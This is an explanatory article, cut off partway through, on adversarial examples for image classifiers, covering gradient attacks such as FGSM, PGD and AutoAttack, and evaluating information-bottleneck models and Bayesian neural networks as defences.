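# Variational information bottlenecks and Bayesian neural networks as defences against adversarial examples

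## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and the two kinds of model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, a neural network might correctly label a photograph of a horse, but label it "dog" after an attacker changes each pixel by an amount most people would not notice. Researchers have known of this weakness since 2013 and have proposed many defences, but later attacks defeated most of them.

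Two proposed defences come from probability theory. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) passes the image through a noisy, compressed representation before classifying it. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages its predictions over many possible settings of its weights. Whether either one appears to make a classifier harder to fool depends partly on the attack used to test it, because a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

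Most of the experiments use two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as frog and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing.

### Attacks as a search for the worst permitted change

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an image, y is its correct label and the loss measures how badly the network does on that pair. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as a constrained maximisation:

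maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The radius ε is the largest permitted change. If x + δ is a legal image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and the network mislabels it, then x + δ is an adversarial example. The loss only guides the search for δ and does not determine whether the attack succeeds.

The bars around δ denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1, the l-infinity size is 0.1 and the l2 size is 2.8. The usual l-infinity radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The usual l2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The l-infinity radius is larger on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are ink or blank paper, and a person can still read the digit after a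 large change.

The l-infinity radius has a natural ceiling of 0.5, because at that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this point against an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy at a radius of 0.7, arguing that its attack had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

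x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For example, suppose a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 1, −3) labels a four-pixel image "class A" when the weighted sum of its pixels is above zero. For the image (0.50, 0.20, 0.90, 0.40), the sum is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.5, so the classifier answers A, which we assume is correct. The loss rises as the sum falls, so the signs of its gradient with respect to the pixels are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.1, FGSM produces (0.40, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50). The new sum is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.2, so changing each pixel by only 0.1 flips the label.

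The sum fell by 0.7, which is ε times the total size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, with n pixels and weights of average size m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even when the limit on each pixel stays the same. At the same average weight size, an image of 784 pixels would allow a shift of about 137. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, and on MNIST at radius 0.25, a single FGSM step made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the test images.

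Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. In the example, with α = 0.04, the first pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.46, then 0.42, then 0.38. That is 0.12 from its starting value, so the projection returns it to 0.40. On a linear classifier, PGD therefore reaches the same point as FGSM. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the input changes, so PGD can follow a curved path that FGSM would miss because it computes the gradient only once, at the start.

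PGD usually begins at a random point inside the permitted region, and a restart is a new run from another random point in that region. The attack succeeds if any run does. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Restarts still reduced the accuracy of their best MNIST network a little, from 93.2 per cent against one run of 40 steps to 90.4 per cent against 20 such runs.

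All this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its weights. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) defines black-box access as a setting in which the attacker typically sees only the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can search by trial and error, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target model. Researchers normally judge a defence under white-box access because they want to know its worst-case performance.

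### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated radius. The attack is part of the definition. Here is what happened to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at radius 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on clean images | 86.0% |
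| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained the same way | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Both 86 and 46 per cent are accurate reports of this network's measured robustness, but the lower figure is more informative. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, while a failed search does not prove that no such example exists. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. If testers count an image as lost when any attack succeeds on it, further attacks can lower the figure but never raise it.

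Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned that reasoning into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so they need no tuning, and an image counts as a failure for the model if any attack succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. The first uses the ordinary loss. The second targets each of nine wrong labels in turn, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image.

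Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues did well, with a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent. The conjecture about PGD therefore held for the network that inspired it but failed badly for several others. AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and relies on it. However, Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

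Gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation, is the main reason why figures collapse in this way. It occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. One simple cause is overconfidence. If a network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual loss is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence in this state and divided its class scores by a constant. This restored the gradients without changing any labels, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of its robust accuracy. Another model in their survey had 89.48 per cent accuracy under the first part of AutoAttack but 0.00 per cent under the second, so it was no harder to fool than an undefended network.

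An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Wang recently used this approach to test Wang's own defence, a classifier that compares each image with prototypes that depend on a provisional label. When that label flips, the prototypes jump, which disrupts attacks that follow gradients. Wang therefore built smooth approximations of the classifier, attacked those, and tried the resulting images on the real one. Attacks on models with random outputs also need to account for the randomness. When Croce and Hein attacked three randomised CIFAR-10 models, they averaged the gradient over 20 runs at every step and found robust accuracies about 6, 23 and 27 points lower than reported. These results should concern advocates of VIB classifiers and BNNs, which also commonly make random draws when they predict.

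### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted. Each training step attacks the current batch of images, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. The inner loop maximises the loss over δ, and the outer loop minimises the result over θ. The attack in the inner loop must be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at the larger radii, the network learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of changes but had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD produced the network in the table. Its robust accuracy of 45.8 per cent, published at a conference in 2018, became the figure for later defences to beat.

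That figure is now out of date. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary network on their CIFAR-10 list scores 94.78 per cent on clean images and 0.00 per cent under attack at radius 8/255. The top entry scores 93.68 and 73.71 per cent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was produced, by adversarial training on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Wang still treats it as the leading model in 2026.

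Researchers have reported higher robust accuracies outside the leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.28 per cent for a modified version of the same network, but the leaderboard lists the modified model at 73.10, below the original. Wang reports 76.4 per cent after replacing the network's final layer, against 74.1 for the unmodified network under the same tests. Gains of this size are hard to interpret until other people have attacked the models.

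A robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, however much computing power was used. Three members of the team then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that their network had misclassified. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy came to 90.46 per cent, because some of the attacked images no longer showed the original object clearly or seemed to show a different one. Three people are a small sample, but the agreement between the two estimates is suggestive. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images, and *VanillaBench* (2026) finds a substantial loss even in comparison with an ordinary network of the same architecture.

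Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard any model with randomness in its forward pass, the computation that turns an image into a label. They argue that such randomness often hampers gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness. This rule excludes VIB classifiers and BNNs that draw fresh samples for each prediction, so the evidence on both methods has to come from individual papers.

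### Noise in the representation, uncertainty in the weights

A VIB classifier consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a set of averages and spreads, the model draws random numbers with those averages and spreads, and the decoder predicts the label from the drawn numbers alone. Training rewards correct labels and penalises information about the image that reaches the decoder. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tests an MNIST version in which each draw consists of 256 numbers and the model averages its answer over 12 draws.

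People hoped that VIB would work as a defence because adversarial changes seem to exploit fine detail that has little to do with what the picture shows, and VIB penalises a model for the information it keeps, which encourages it to discard such detail. The noise might also drown out whatever small change remains. Noise by itself, however, is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise added to the pixels, and FGSM still fooled them 86 to 90 per cent of the time, about as often as it fooled a network trained without noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push the same way. The case for VIB therefore has to rest on the noise being in a learned representation, where training can determine which information is kept.

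A BNN has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. This distribution, the posterior, gives higher probability to weight settings that fit the training data and agree with prior assumptions. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate it. To classify an image, the model draws several weight settings from the approximation, runs the image through each resulting network and averages the predictions.

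Researchers hoped that Bayesian neural networks would help against adversarial examples in two ways. An attacker would have to fool the average of many networks sampled from the posterior, which ought to be harder than fooling one. The sampled networks should also agree on images like those in the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement would reveal adversarial examples if they lie away from the ordinary data. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) disputes the idea but grants that it was plausible in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt the benefit of averaging when they listed it among the general-purpose techniques that do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. Averaging over a posterior is more principled than averaging a handful of separately trained networks, but networks drawn from the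 posterior have all learned from the same data, so a change that fools one may well fool the rest.

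## The case for a compressed representation

The idea behind VIB is older than the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses how to summarise a signal when only part of it matters. A transcript of a speech, for example, contains far less information than a recording but preserves the words. The method uses a second variable to define what is relevant, and looks for the shortest summary of the signal that still predicts that variable. In an image classifier, the signal X is the image, the relevant variable Y is its label, and the summary Z is the representation that the encoder passes to the decoder.

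Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another. I(Z;Y) is high when the representation predicts the label well, and I(Z;X) is high when it preserves a lot of detail about the image. The information bottleneck objective trades one against the other:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X)

When β is zero, an exact copy of the image is as good as any other representation. As β grows, a detail has to help more in predicting the label to be worth keeping. A large β means strong compression in the form above, which Alemi and most later authors use, but little compression in the paper by Tishby and colleagues, where β multiplies the other term.

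MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a label carries about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. An image of 784 pixels carries far more, and the β term pushes the encoder to discard the surplus.

### Turning the objective into a training loss

Tishby and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding the best summary, but it needs a complete table of how often each signal occurs with each value of the relevant variable. Nobody has such a table for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) avoids the need for one by replacing both mutual informations with bounds that a neural network can estimate.

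The method starts with an encoder p(z|x), which gives the probability of each code z for an image x without using the label. The encoder and the data together determine how often each code occurs overall, p(z), and how likely each label is for a given code, p(y|z). Calculating either would mean summing over every possible image, so Alemi and colleagues replace each with a simpler distribution.

They can do this safely because of a property of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q approximates a distribution p:

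KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p − log q]

Here E means the average over draws from p. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and is never negative, so E[log q] can never exceed E[log p]. Applied to the label, this gives

I(Z;Y) = E[log p(y|z)] + H(Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y)

The stand-in q(y|z) is the decoder. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the code. It depends only on the data, so it does not affect training. The remaining term is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed. Training the decoder to predict well therefore raises a lower bound on how much information the code contains about the label.

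For the compression term, Alemi and colleagues replace p(z) with a fixed reference distribution r(z), usually a standard normal. Because log p(z) enters with a minus sign, the replacement can only make the total larger:

I(Z;X) = E[log p(z|x)] − E[log p(z)] ≤ E[log p(z|x)] − E[log r(z)]

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between an image's code distribution and the reference, averaged over images. It exceeds the mutual information by KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)), so a penalty of 50 bits means the code holds at most 50 bits about the image.

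Subtracting an upper bound from a lower bound gives a lower bound on the whole objective. Reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise over N training images:

loss = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β · KL(p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)) }

One obstacle remains, because training needs gradients and a random draw has none. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, supplied the solution, known as the reparameterisation trick. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the model computes

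z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε

where ε is a draw from a standard normal. All the randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on the network's weights, so gradients can flow through μ and σ as usual. With Gaussian codes and a standard normal reference, the penalty also has an exact formula, which sums over the numbers in the code:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The penalty is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. All images then have the same code distribution, so the decoder's predictions are no better than guesses.

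### How the noise is meant to absorb an attack

Suppose the code is a single number. An encoder that gives an image a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 uses ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 3.81 nats, or about 5.5 bits. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it uses ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits. A mean far from zero and a small spread both use more information, so a larger β pushes the encoder towards means closer to zero and larger spreads.

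If an attacker alters the image so that the mean moves by 0.5, the shift is five standard deviations for the 5.5-bit code but only one for the 1.2-bit code. Someone guessing from a single draw whether the mean had moved could be right 99 per cent of the time with the precise code, but only 69 per cent of the time with the noisy one. The noise also obscures the shift for the decoder. The decoder learned during training to give the correct label across the range of codes that the noise produces, and after a shift of one standard deviation most draws still fall within that range. Alemi and colleagues gave this as their intuition for why VIB should resist attacks: the encoder maps each image to a distribution instead of a point, so small, idiosyncratic changes are harder to pass through to the decoder.

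They also illustrated the effect by training MNIST models with a code of only two numbers and plotting each test image's code distribution as an ellipse. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, the ellipses for images of the same digit overlapped heavily, while those for different digits remained mostly separate. At higher values, the ellipses for different digits overlapped too. A defender wants the intermediate case, because the code identifies the digit but reveals little about which image produced it.

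However, the worked example assumes that the attacker can move the mean by the same 0.5 in both cases. The penalty applies to training images, and no term in the loss limits how far μ can move when a few pixels change, so the example does not show whether a low I(X;Z) limits the worst-case change.

### Early results on MNIST and ImageNet

Alemi and colleagues tested VIB four years before AutoAttack existed, and their results made the method look promising. Korshunova and colleagues later concluded that such tests had overestimated its robustness.

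For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder that passes the 784 pixels through two layers of 1,024 units and outputs 2K numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the K numbers in the code. The decoder is a single linear layer, followed by a softmax function that turns its scores into probabilities. K is 256 and the model averages over 12 random draws of the code, as in the version that Korshunova and colleagues later tested. Averaging gives an attacker a more consistent gradient, which makes the test fairer than attacking a single random draw.

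Compression slightly improved accuracy on unperturbed images. With β = 0.001 the model misclassified 1.13 per cent of test images, against 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the code held roughly 10 to 100 bits of information, as measured by the penalty. At higher β, this measure fell below the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits, and the error rate rose sharply.

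The researchers then attacked the first 1,000 test images with FGSM at radii from 0.35 to 0.5. An ordinary network kept about 5 per cent accuracy at the smallest radius and 1 per cent at the largest. A network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, kept about 16 and 5 per cent. VIB beat both, and its lead generally widened as β rose. But Alemi and colleagues plotted VIB's accuracy as a multiple of each baseline's, which makes gains look large when the baseline is tiny, since ten times 1 per cent is only 10 per cent. They also scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.5 in their tests equals 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

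Their other attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses an optimiser to search over many steps for the smallest l2 change that produces a wrong label, or a particular wrong label in the targeted version. It has no fixed radius. On the same 1,000 images, it reduced the ordinary and dropout networks to 0 per cent accuracy, while VIB models did significantly better over a broad range of β. In a smaller test, the researchers tried to get the first ten zeros in the test set classified as ones. Against VIB models with a reasonably large β, the attack often reached its step limit before succeeding. When it succeeded, it needed larger changes, concentrated in fewer pixels.

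Alemi and colleagues also ran their VIB models with the noise switched off, feeding the decoder only the means, and noticed no difference. This fits poorly with the intended mechanism, because it means that noise at prediction time cannot have absorbed the attacks. If compression was helping, it must have helped during training, either by making the means less sensitive to small changes in the input or by teaching the decoder to give the same label across a wide region around each mean.

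It is also awkward that VIB models resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack surprisingly well as β approached zero, where there is almost no pressure to compress. Alemi and colleagues explained this with a theorem by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who proved that quadratic classifiers have more capacity for robustness than linear ones. A linear decoder fed with Gaussian noise behaves approximately like a quadratic classifier, because averaging over the noise adds a correction that is quadratic in the predicted probabilities. But that correction is proportional to the variance of the noise, and Alemi and colleagues also report that the variance tends towards zero as β does. The explanation therefore weakens in the case it is supposed to cover. The same pattern would appear if the attack was failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

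The researchers also tested VIB on ImageNet, a harder dataset of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They took an existing network, Inception ResNet V2, which had 80.4 per cent accuracy, and used the VIB loss only to train a new classifier on the 1,536 numbers the network computes for each photograph just before its final layer. With β = 0.01, the classifier reached 80.12 per cent accuracy using about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty, it used more than 10,000 bits per image and reached 78.87 per cent.

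They then used the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack to try to make the VIB classifier label 30 photographs "soccer ball". The attack failed to produce that label in 13 cases, but always succeeded against the deterministic networks. It also made much larger changes to the photographs when attacking VIB, with a mean l2 size of 43.3 against 6.5 for a deterministic classifier trained on the same features. The mean for the unmodified Inception network was 14.4, so VIB's advantage over the network that people would actually have used was about threefold.

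All 30 attacks on VIB nevertheless caused a misclassification, with no limit on how much they could change the photograph. When the classifier didn't answer "soccer ball", it gave some other wrong label. Alemi and colleagues called this partial robustness, since an attacker would find it harder to choose the error but could still cause one.

### Comparing each image with its own class

The VIB penalty has an odd feature, which is that it also taxes the information that the classifier needs. Because the code depends only on the image, the information in it splits into two parts:

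I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(Z;Y) is what the code reveals about the label, and I(X;Z|Y) is whatever else it reveals about the image to someone who already knows the label. For a picture of a boot, the latter might include its colour, its angle and the texture of the leather. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed penalising only this residual part. The resulting method, CEB, has the objective

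maximise I(Z;Y) − e^(−ρ) · I(X;Z|Y)

A lower ρ means more compression. In principle this is the same problem as before, since substituting the equation for I(Z;X) into the original objective gives CEB's objective when β = 1/(1 + e^ρ). The methods differ when a network has to approximate the objective. VIB compares every image's code with one common reference distribution, whereas CEB learns a separate reference q(z|y) for each class, called the class-conditional marginal, and compares each image's code only with the reference for its class.

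Suppose again that the code is a single number, now with a fixed standard deviation of 1, and that images of boots have codes centred on 5. The penalty for each boot is ½ · 5² = 12.5 nats, or about 18 bits, when the reference is a standard normal, and zero when it is a class reference also centred on 5. With that class reference, an unusual boot with a code centred on 6 has a penalty of ½ · 1² = 0.5 nats. CEB therefore penalises only differences between images of the same class, so it can keep the classes far apart without increasing the penalty.

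Fischer and Alemi describe CEB as a tighter approximation to the original objective than VIB. *The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2025) notes that Geiger and Fischer later found this to be true only under certain conditions.

Fischer presented the link to adversarial robustness as a hypothesis to test. Images contain sturdy features, such as the outline of a boot, and fragile ones, such as faint textures that happen to correlate with a label but are easily changed. If a code gives each feature only the weight its predictive value justifies, an attacker who relies on fragile features must change them much more, and may exceed the permitted radius before the label flips.

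To test this, Fischer trained 60 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten categories. Four were ordinary networks, and the rest were split between VIB and CEB, with four networks for each method at each of seven values of ρ. Fischer then used PGD to try to make the networks classify images as "trouser". CEB resisted this attack better than VIB at every ρ, and both became more robust as ρ fell. At ρ = 0, both methods converged to 2.3 nats of information, the amount needed to name one of ten classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time against the ordinary network, but only 35.8 per cent of the time against both the CEB model with ρ = 0 and the VIB model with the corresponding setting, so CEB had no advantage over VIB against this attack.

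The compression penalty for an individual image, which Fischer calls its rate, also helped detect adversarial examples. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, it separated Carlini–Wagner examples from ordinary images with no false positives, compared with a false-positive rate of 15.4 per cent when using the ordinary network's uncertainty. However, the attack was designed to change the label, without any constraint to keep the compression penalty normal.

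### The claim to beat adversarial training

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) made the boldest claim, that CEB could outperform adversarial training even on the attack used in that training, without any loss of clean accuracy. This would have been a remarkable result, because adversarial training had cut the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 95.5 to 87.3 per cent, and that of a well-known ImageNet network from 78.81 to 62.32 per cent. Adversarial training also requires the defender to choose an attack in advance, whereas CEB never uses adversarial examples in training.

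Their simple version of CEB uses an ordinary network to produce the code. During training, the model adds standard normal noise to the code before a linear layer predicts the label. The penalty is half the squared distance between the code and a learned centre for the correct class, multiplied by e^(−ρ). The model adds no noise at test time, so the robustness would have to come from the layout of the codes. Training pulls the codes for images of the same class together, and the noise raises the loss when codes for different classes are close.

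On CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks with ρ from −1 to 5, using a Wide ResNet similar to the adversarially trained network. Those with ρ below 1 did no better than chance. Fischer and Alemi then ran 20 steps of PGD at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, along with an l2 attack chosen to be about as hard for the adversarially trained network. The ordinary network scored 94.4 per cent on clean images, 8 per cent under the l-infinity attack and 66 per cent under the l2 attack. The other CEB networks, with ρ of at least 1, scored between 93.9 and 95.1 per cent on clean images and over 80 per cent under the l2 attack. Many of them also beat the adversarially trained network under the l-infinity attack, and robustness tended to increase as ρ fell.

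The adversarially trained network kept only 45.7 per cent accuracy under the l2 attack, well below the undefended network's 66 per cent. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new kind of attack. That is possible, but the undefended network's high accuracy also suggests that the attack may have been weak. Their step size was 4/3 of the radius divided by the number of steps, so a pixel could move at most 1.33 times the radius in total, which left little room to change direction. The PGD settings that Korshunova and colleagues took from Mądry's work allow about 4.5 times the radius. Fischer and Alemi also plotted values that Mądry had supplied for the adversarially trained network, which makes the comparison less direct.

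The gains also depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals between layers. Fischer and Alemi removed it because networks that included it did much worse under the l-infinity attack. CEB networks with batch normalisation rarely exceeded 10 per cent accuracy under this attack, and an ordinary network with it scored 97.3 per cent on clean images but 0 per cent under attack. Compression helped with or without batch normalisation, but it came nowhere near adversarial training until they removed the component.

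Fischer had reported a similar result with a larger CIFAR-10 network, which reached 97.51 per cent accuracy on clean images and beat the adversarially trained network under PGD except at l-infinity radii between 2/255 and 7/255. Fischer also checked for gradient masking by testing the CEB network on adversarial examples built on two other networks. These fooled it less often than direct attacks did, and Fischer concluded that the network was not masking its gradients. The check rules out one common symptom of gradient masking, but examples built on another network can fail because they transfer badly.

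On ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks with and without CEB, varying their depth and width and whether training included AutoAugment, an automatic scheme for distorting the training images. PGD then tried for ten steps to push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong label. The l-infinity radius was 16/255. The CEB networks in this comparison are those with the best clean accuracy, not the best robustness:

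| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under l2 PGD | Under l-infinity PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no AutoAugment | Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| ResNet50, no AutoAugment | CEB | 77.2% | 19.8% | 9.0% |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 77.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| ResNet50 | CEB | 78.1% | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| ResNet152 | Ordinary | 79.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| ResNet152 | CEB | 80.1% | 30.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet152, double width | Ordinary | 79.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
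| ResNet152, double width | CEB | 80.7% | 32.0% | 20.7% |

CEB improved every figure, and the deepest networks gained the most. Fischer and Alemi took this as a sign that even larger networks would gain more. However, the test is a lenient measure of worst-case robustness, because the attack has only ten steps to make the network predict one particular label out of 1,000, which is harder than causing any error.

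Researchers still build on these results. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) applies the bottleneck objective to a network that learns from two teacher networks. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) introduces a method for learning from mislabelled data and argues that, in theory, the method inherits VIB's robustness. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) estimates mutual information in a new way and achieves better robustness on MNIST than earlier bottleneck methods, but against an attack that takes only a single gradient step.

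Weingarten and colleagues compared the methods more carefully on ImageNet, training each model five times at every setting on top of a fixed, pretrained network. They tested VIB, CEB and their own variant, which adds a term to stop the decoder from becoming overconfident. All three resisted FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack significantly better than an ordinary classifier. Unlike Fischer and Alemi, they found that the bottleneck usually lowered clean accuracy. They left tests with PGD and AutoAttack for future work.

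## The case for averaging over a Bayesian posterior

The early case for VIB rested on an intuition about noise and some encouraging experiments, while the case for Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) also includes a theorem. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that in an idealised BNN the average gradient that guides FGSM and PGD is exactly zero, even when an attacker could fool every network in the average separately. Whether this helps a real BNN depends partly on how well it can compute that average.

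### From a prior to a prediction

A BNN begins with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that expresses what the designer assumes before training. The usual choice gives each weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

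p(w|D) = p(D|w) · p(w) / p(D)

The posterior predictive for a new image x is the average prediction of all possible networks, weighted by posterior probability. A BNN estimates it from M sampled weight settings:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x, wₘ)

Suppose there were only two possible weight settings, A and B, with equal prior probability. If A gives the training labels a probability of 0.06 and B gives them 0.02, the posterior probabilities of A and B are 0.75 and 0.25. If A gives a probability of 0.9 that a new image shows a horse and B gives 0.5, the posterior predictive probability of a horse is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

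Ordinary training would keep A and output 0.9. Minimising the usual loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, so Carbone and colleagues describe ordinary training as an approximation to Bayesian inference that replaces the posterior with a single point at its peak.

The difficulty is computing p(D), which sums the likelihood over every possible weight setting, with each likelihood multiplied by that setting's prior. This is easy with two settings but infeasible with a million continuous weights.

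### Four ways to approximate the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids p(D) by drawing samples without ever computing the posterior's height. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose altitude is

U(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w)

so weight settings that fit the data well lie in valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, with momentum ρ, and simulates its motion in small steps. The total energy is H = U(w) + ½‖ρ‖². Perfect simulation would keep H constant, but finite steps introduce errors, so the algorithm accepts the ball's final position with probability min{1, exp(H_old − H_new)}. If the energy has risen by 0.5, for example, it accepts the move 61 per cent of the time. Otherwise the ball stays where it started and the old position counts again. Repeating this produces a chain of weight settings whose distribution approaches the true posterior.

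HMC takes a lot of computation because each small step needs the gradient over the whole training set. One of the HMC networks that Carbone and colleagues trained on MNIST used 500 samples with ten steps each, which implies 5,000 passes through 60,000 images. Their ordinary networks took at most 25 passes. Feng and colleagues put HMC's practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, although Carbone and colleagues used it on a network with about 1.8 million. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied it to modern architectures by spreading the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

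HMC is considered the gold standard because its samples would match the posterior exactly if a chain ran forever, but real chains stop much sooner. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared separate HMC chains for a CIFAR-10 network. Their predictions agreed on 90 per cent of the ordinary test images but on less than 60 per cent of the images in some other datasets, and their accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image differed by up to 8 per cent. Chains that had all converged to the same posterior should not differ like this. The disagreement is relevant to adversarial examples because they also lie away from the ordinary data.

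Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member q(w) closest to the posterior, as measured by KL(q ‖ posterior). That divergence contains the unknown p(D), but only as a constant, so minimising it is equivalent to minimising

loss = E[−log p(D|w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

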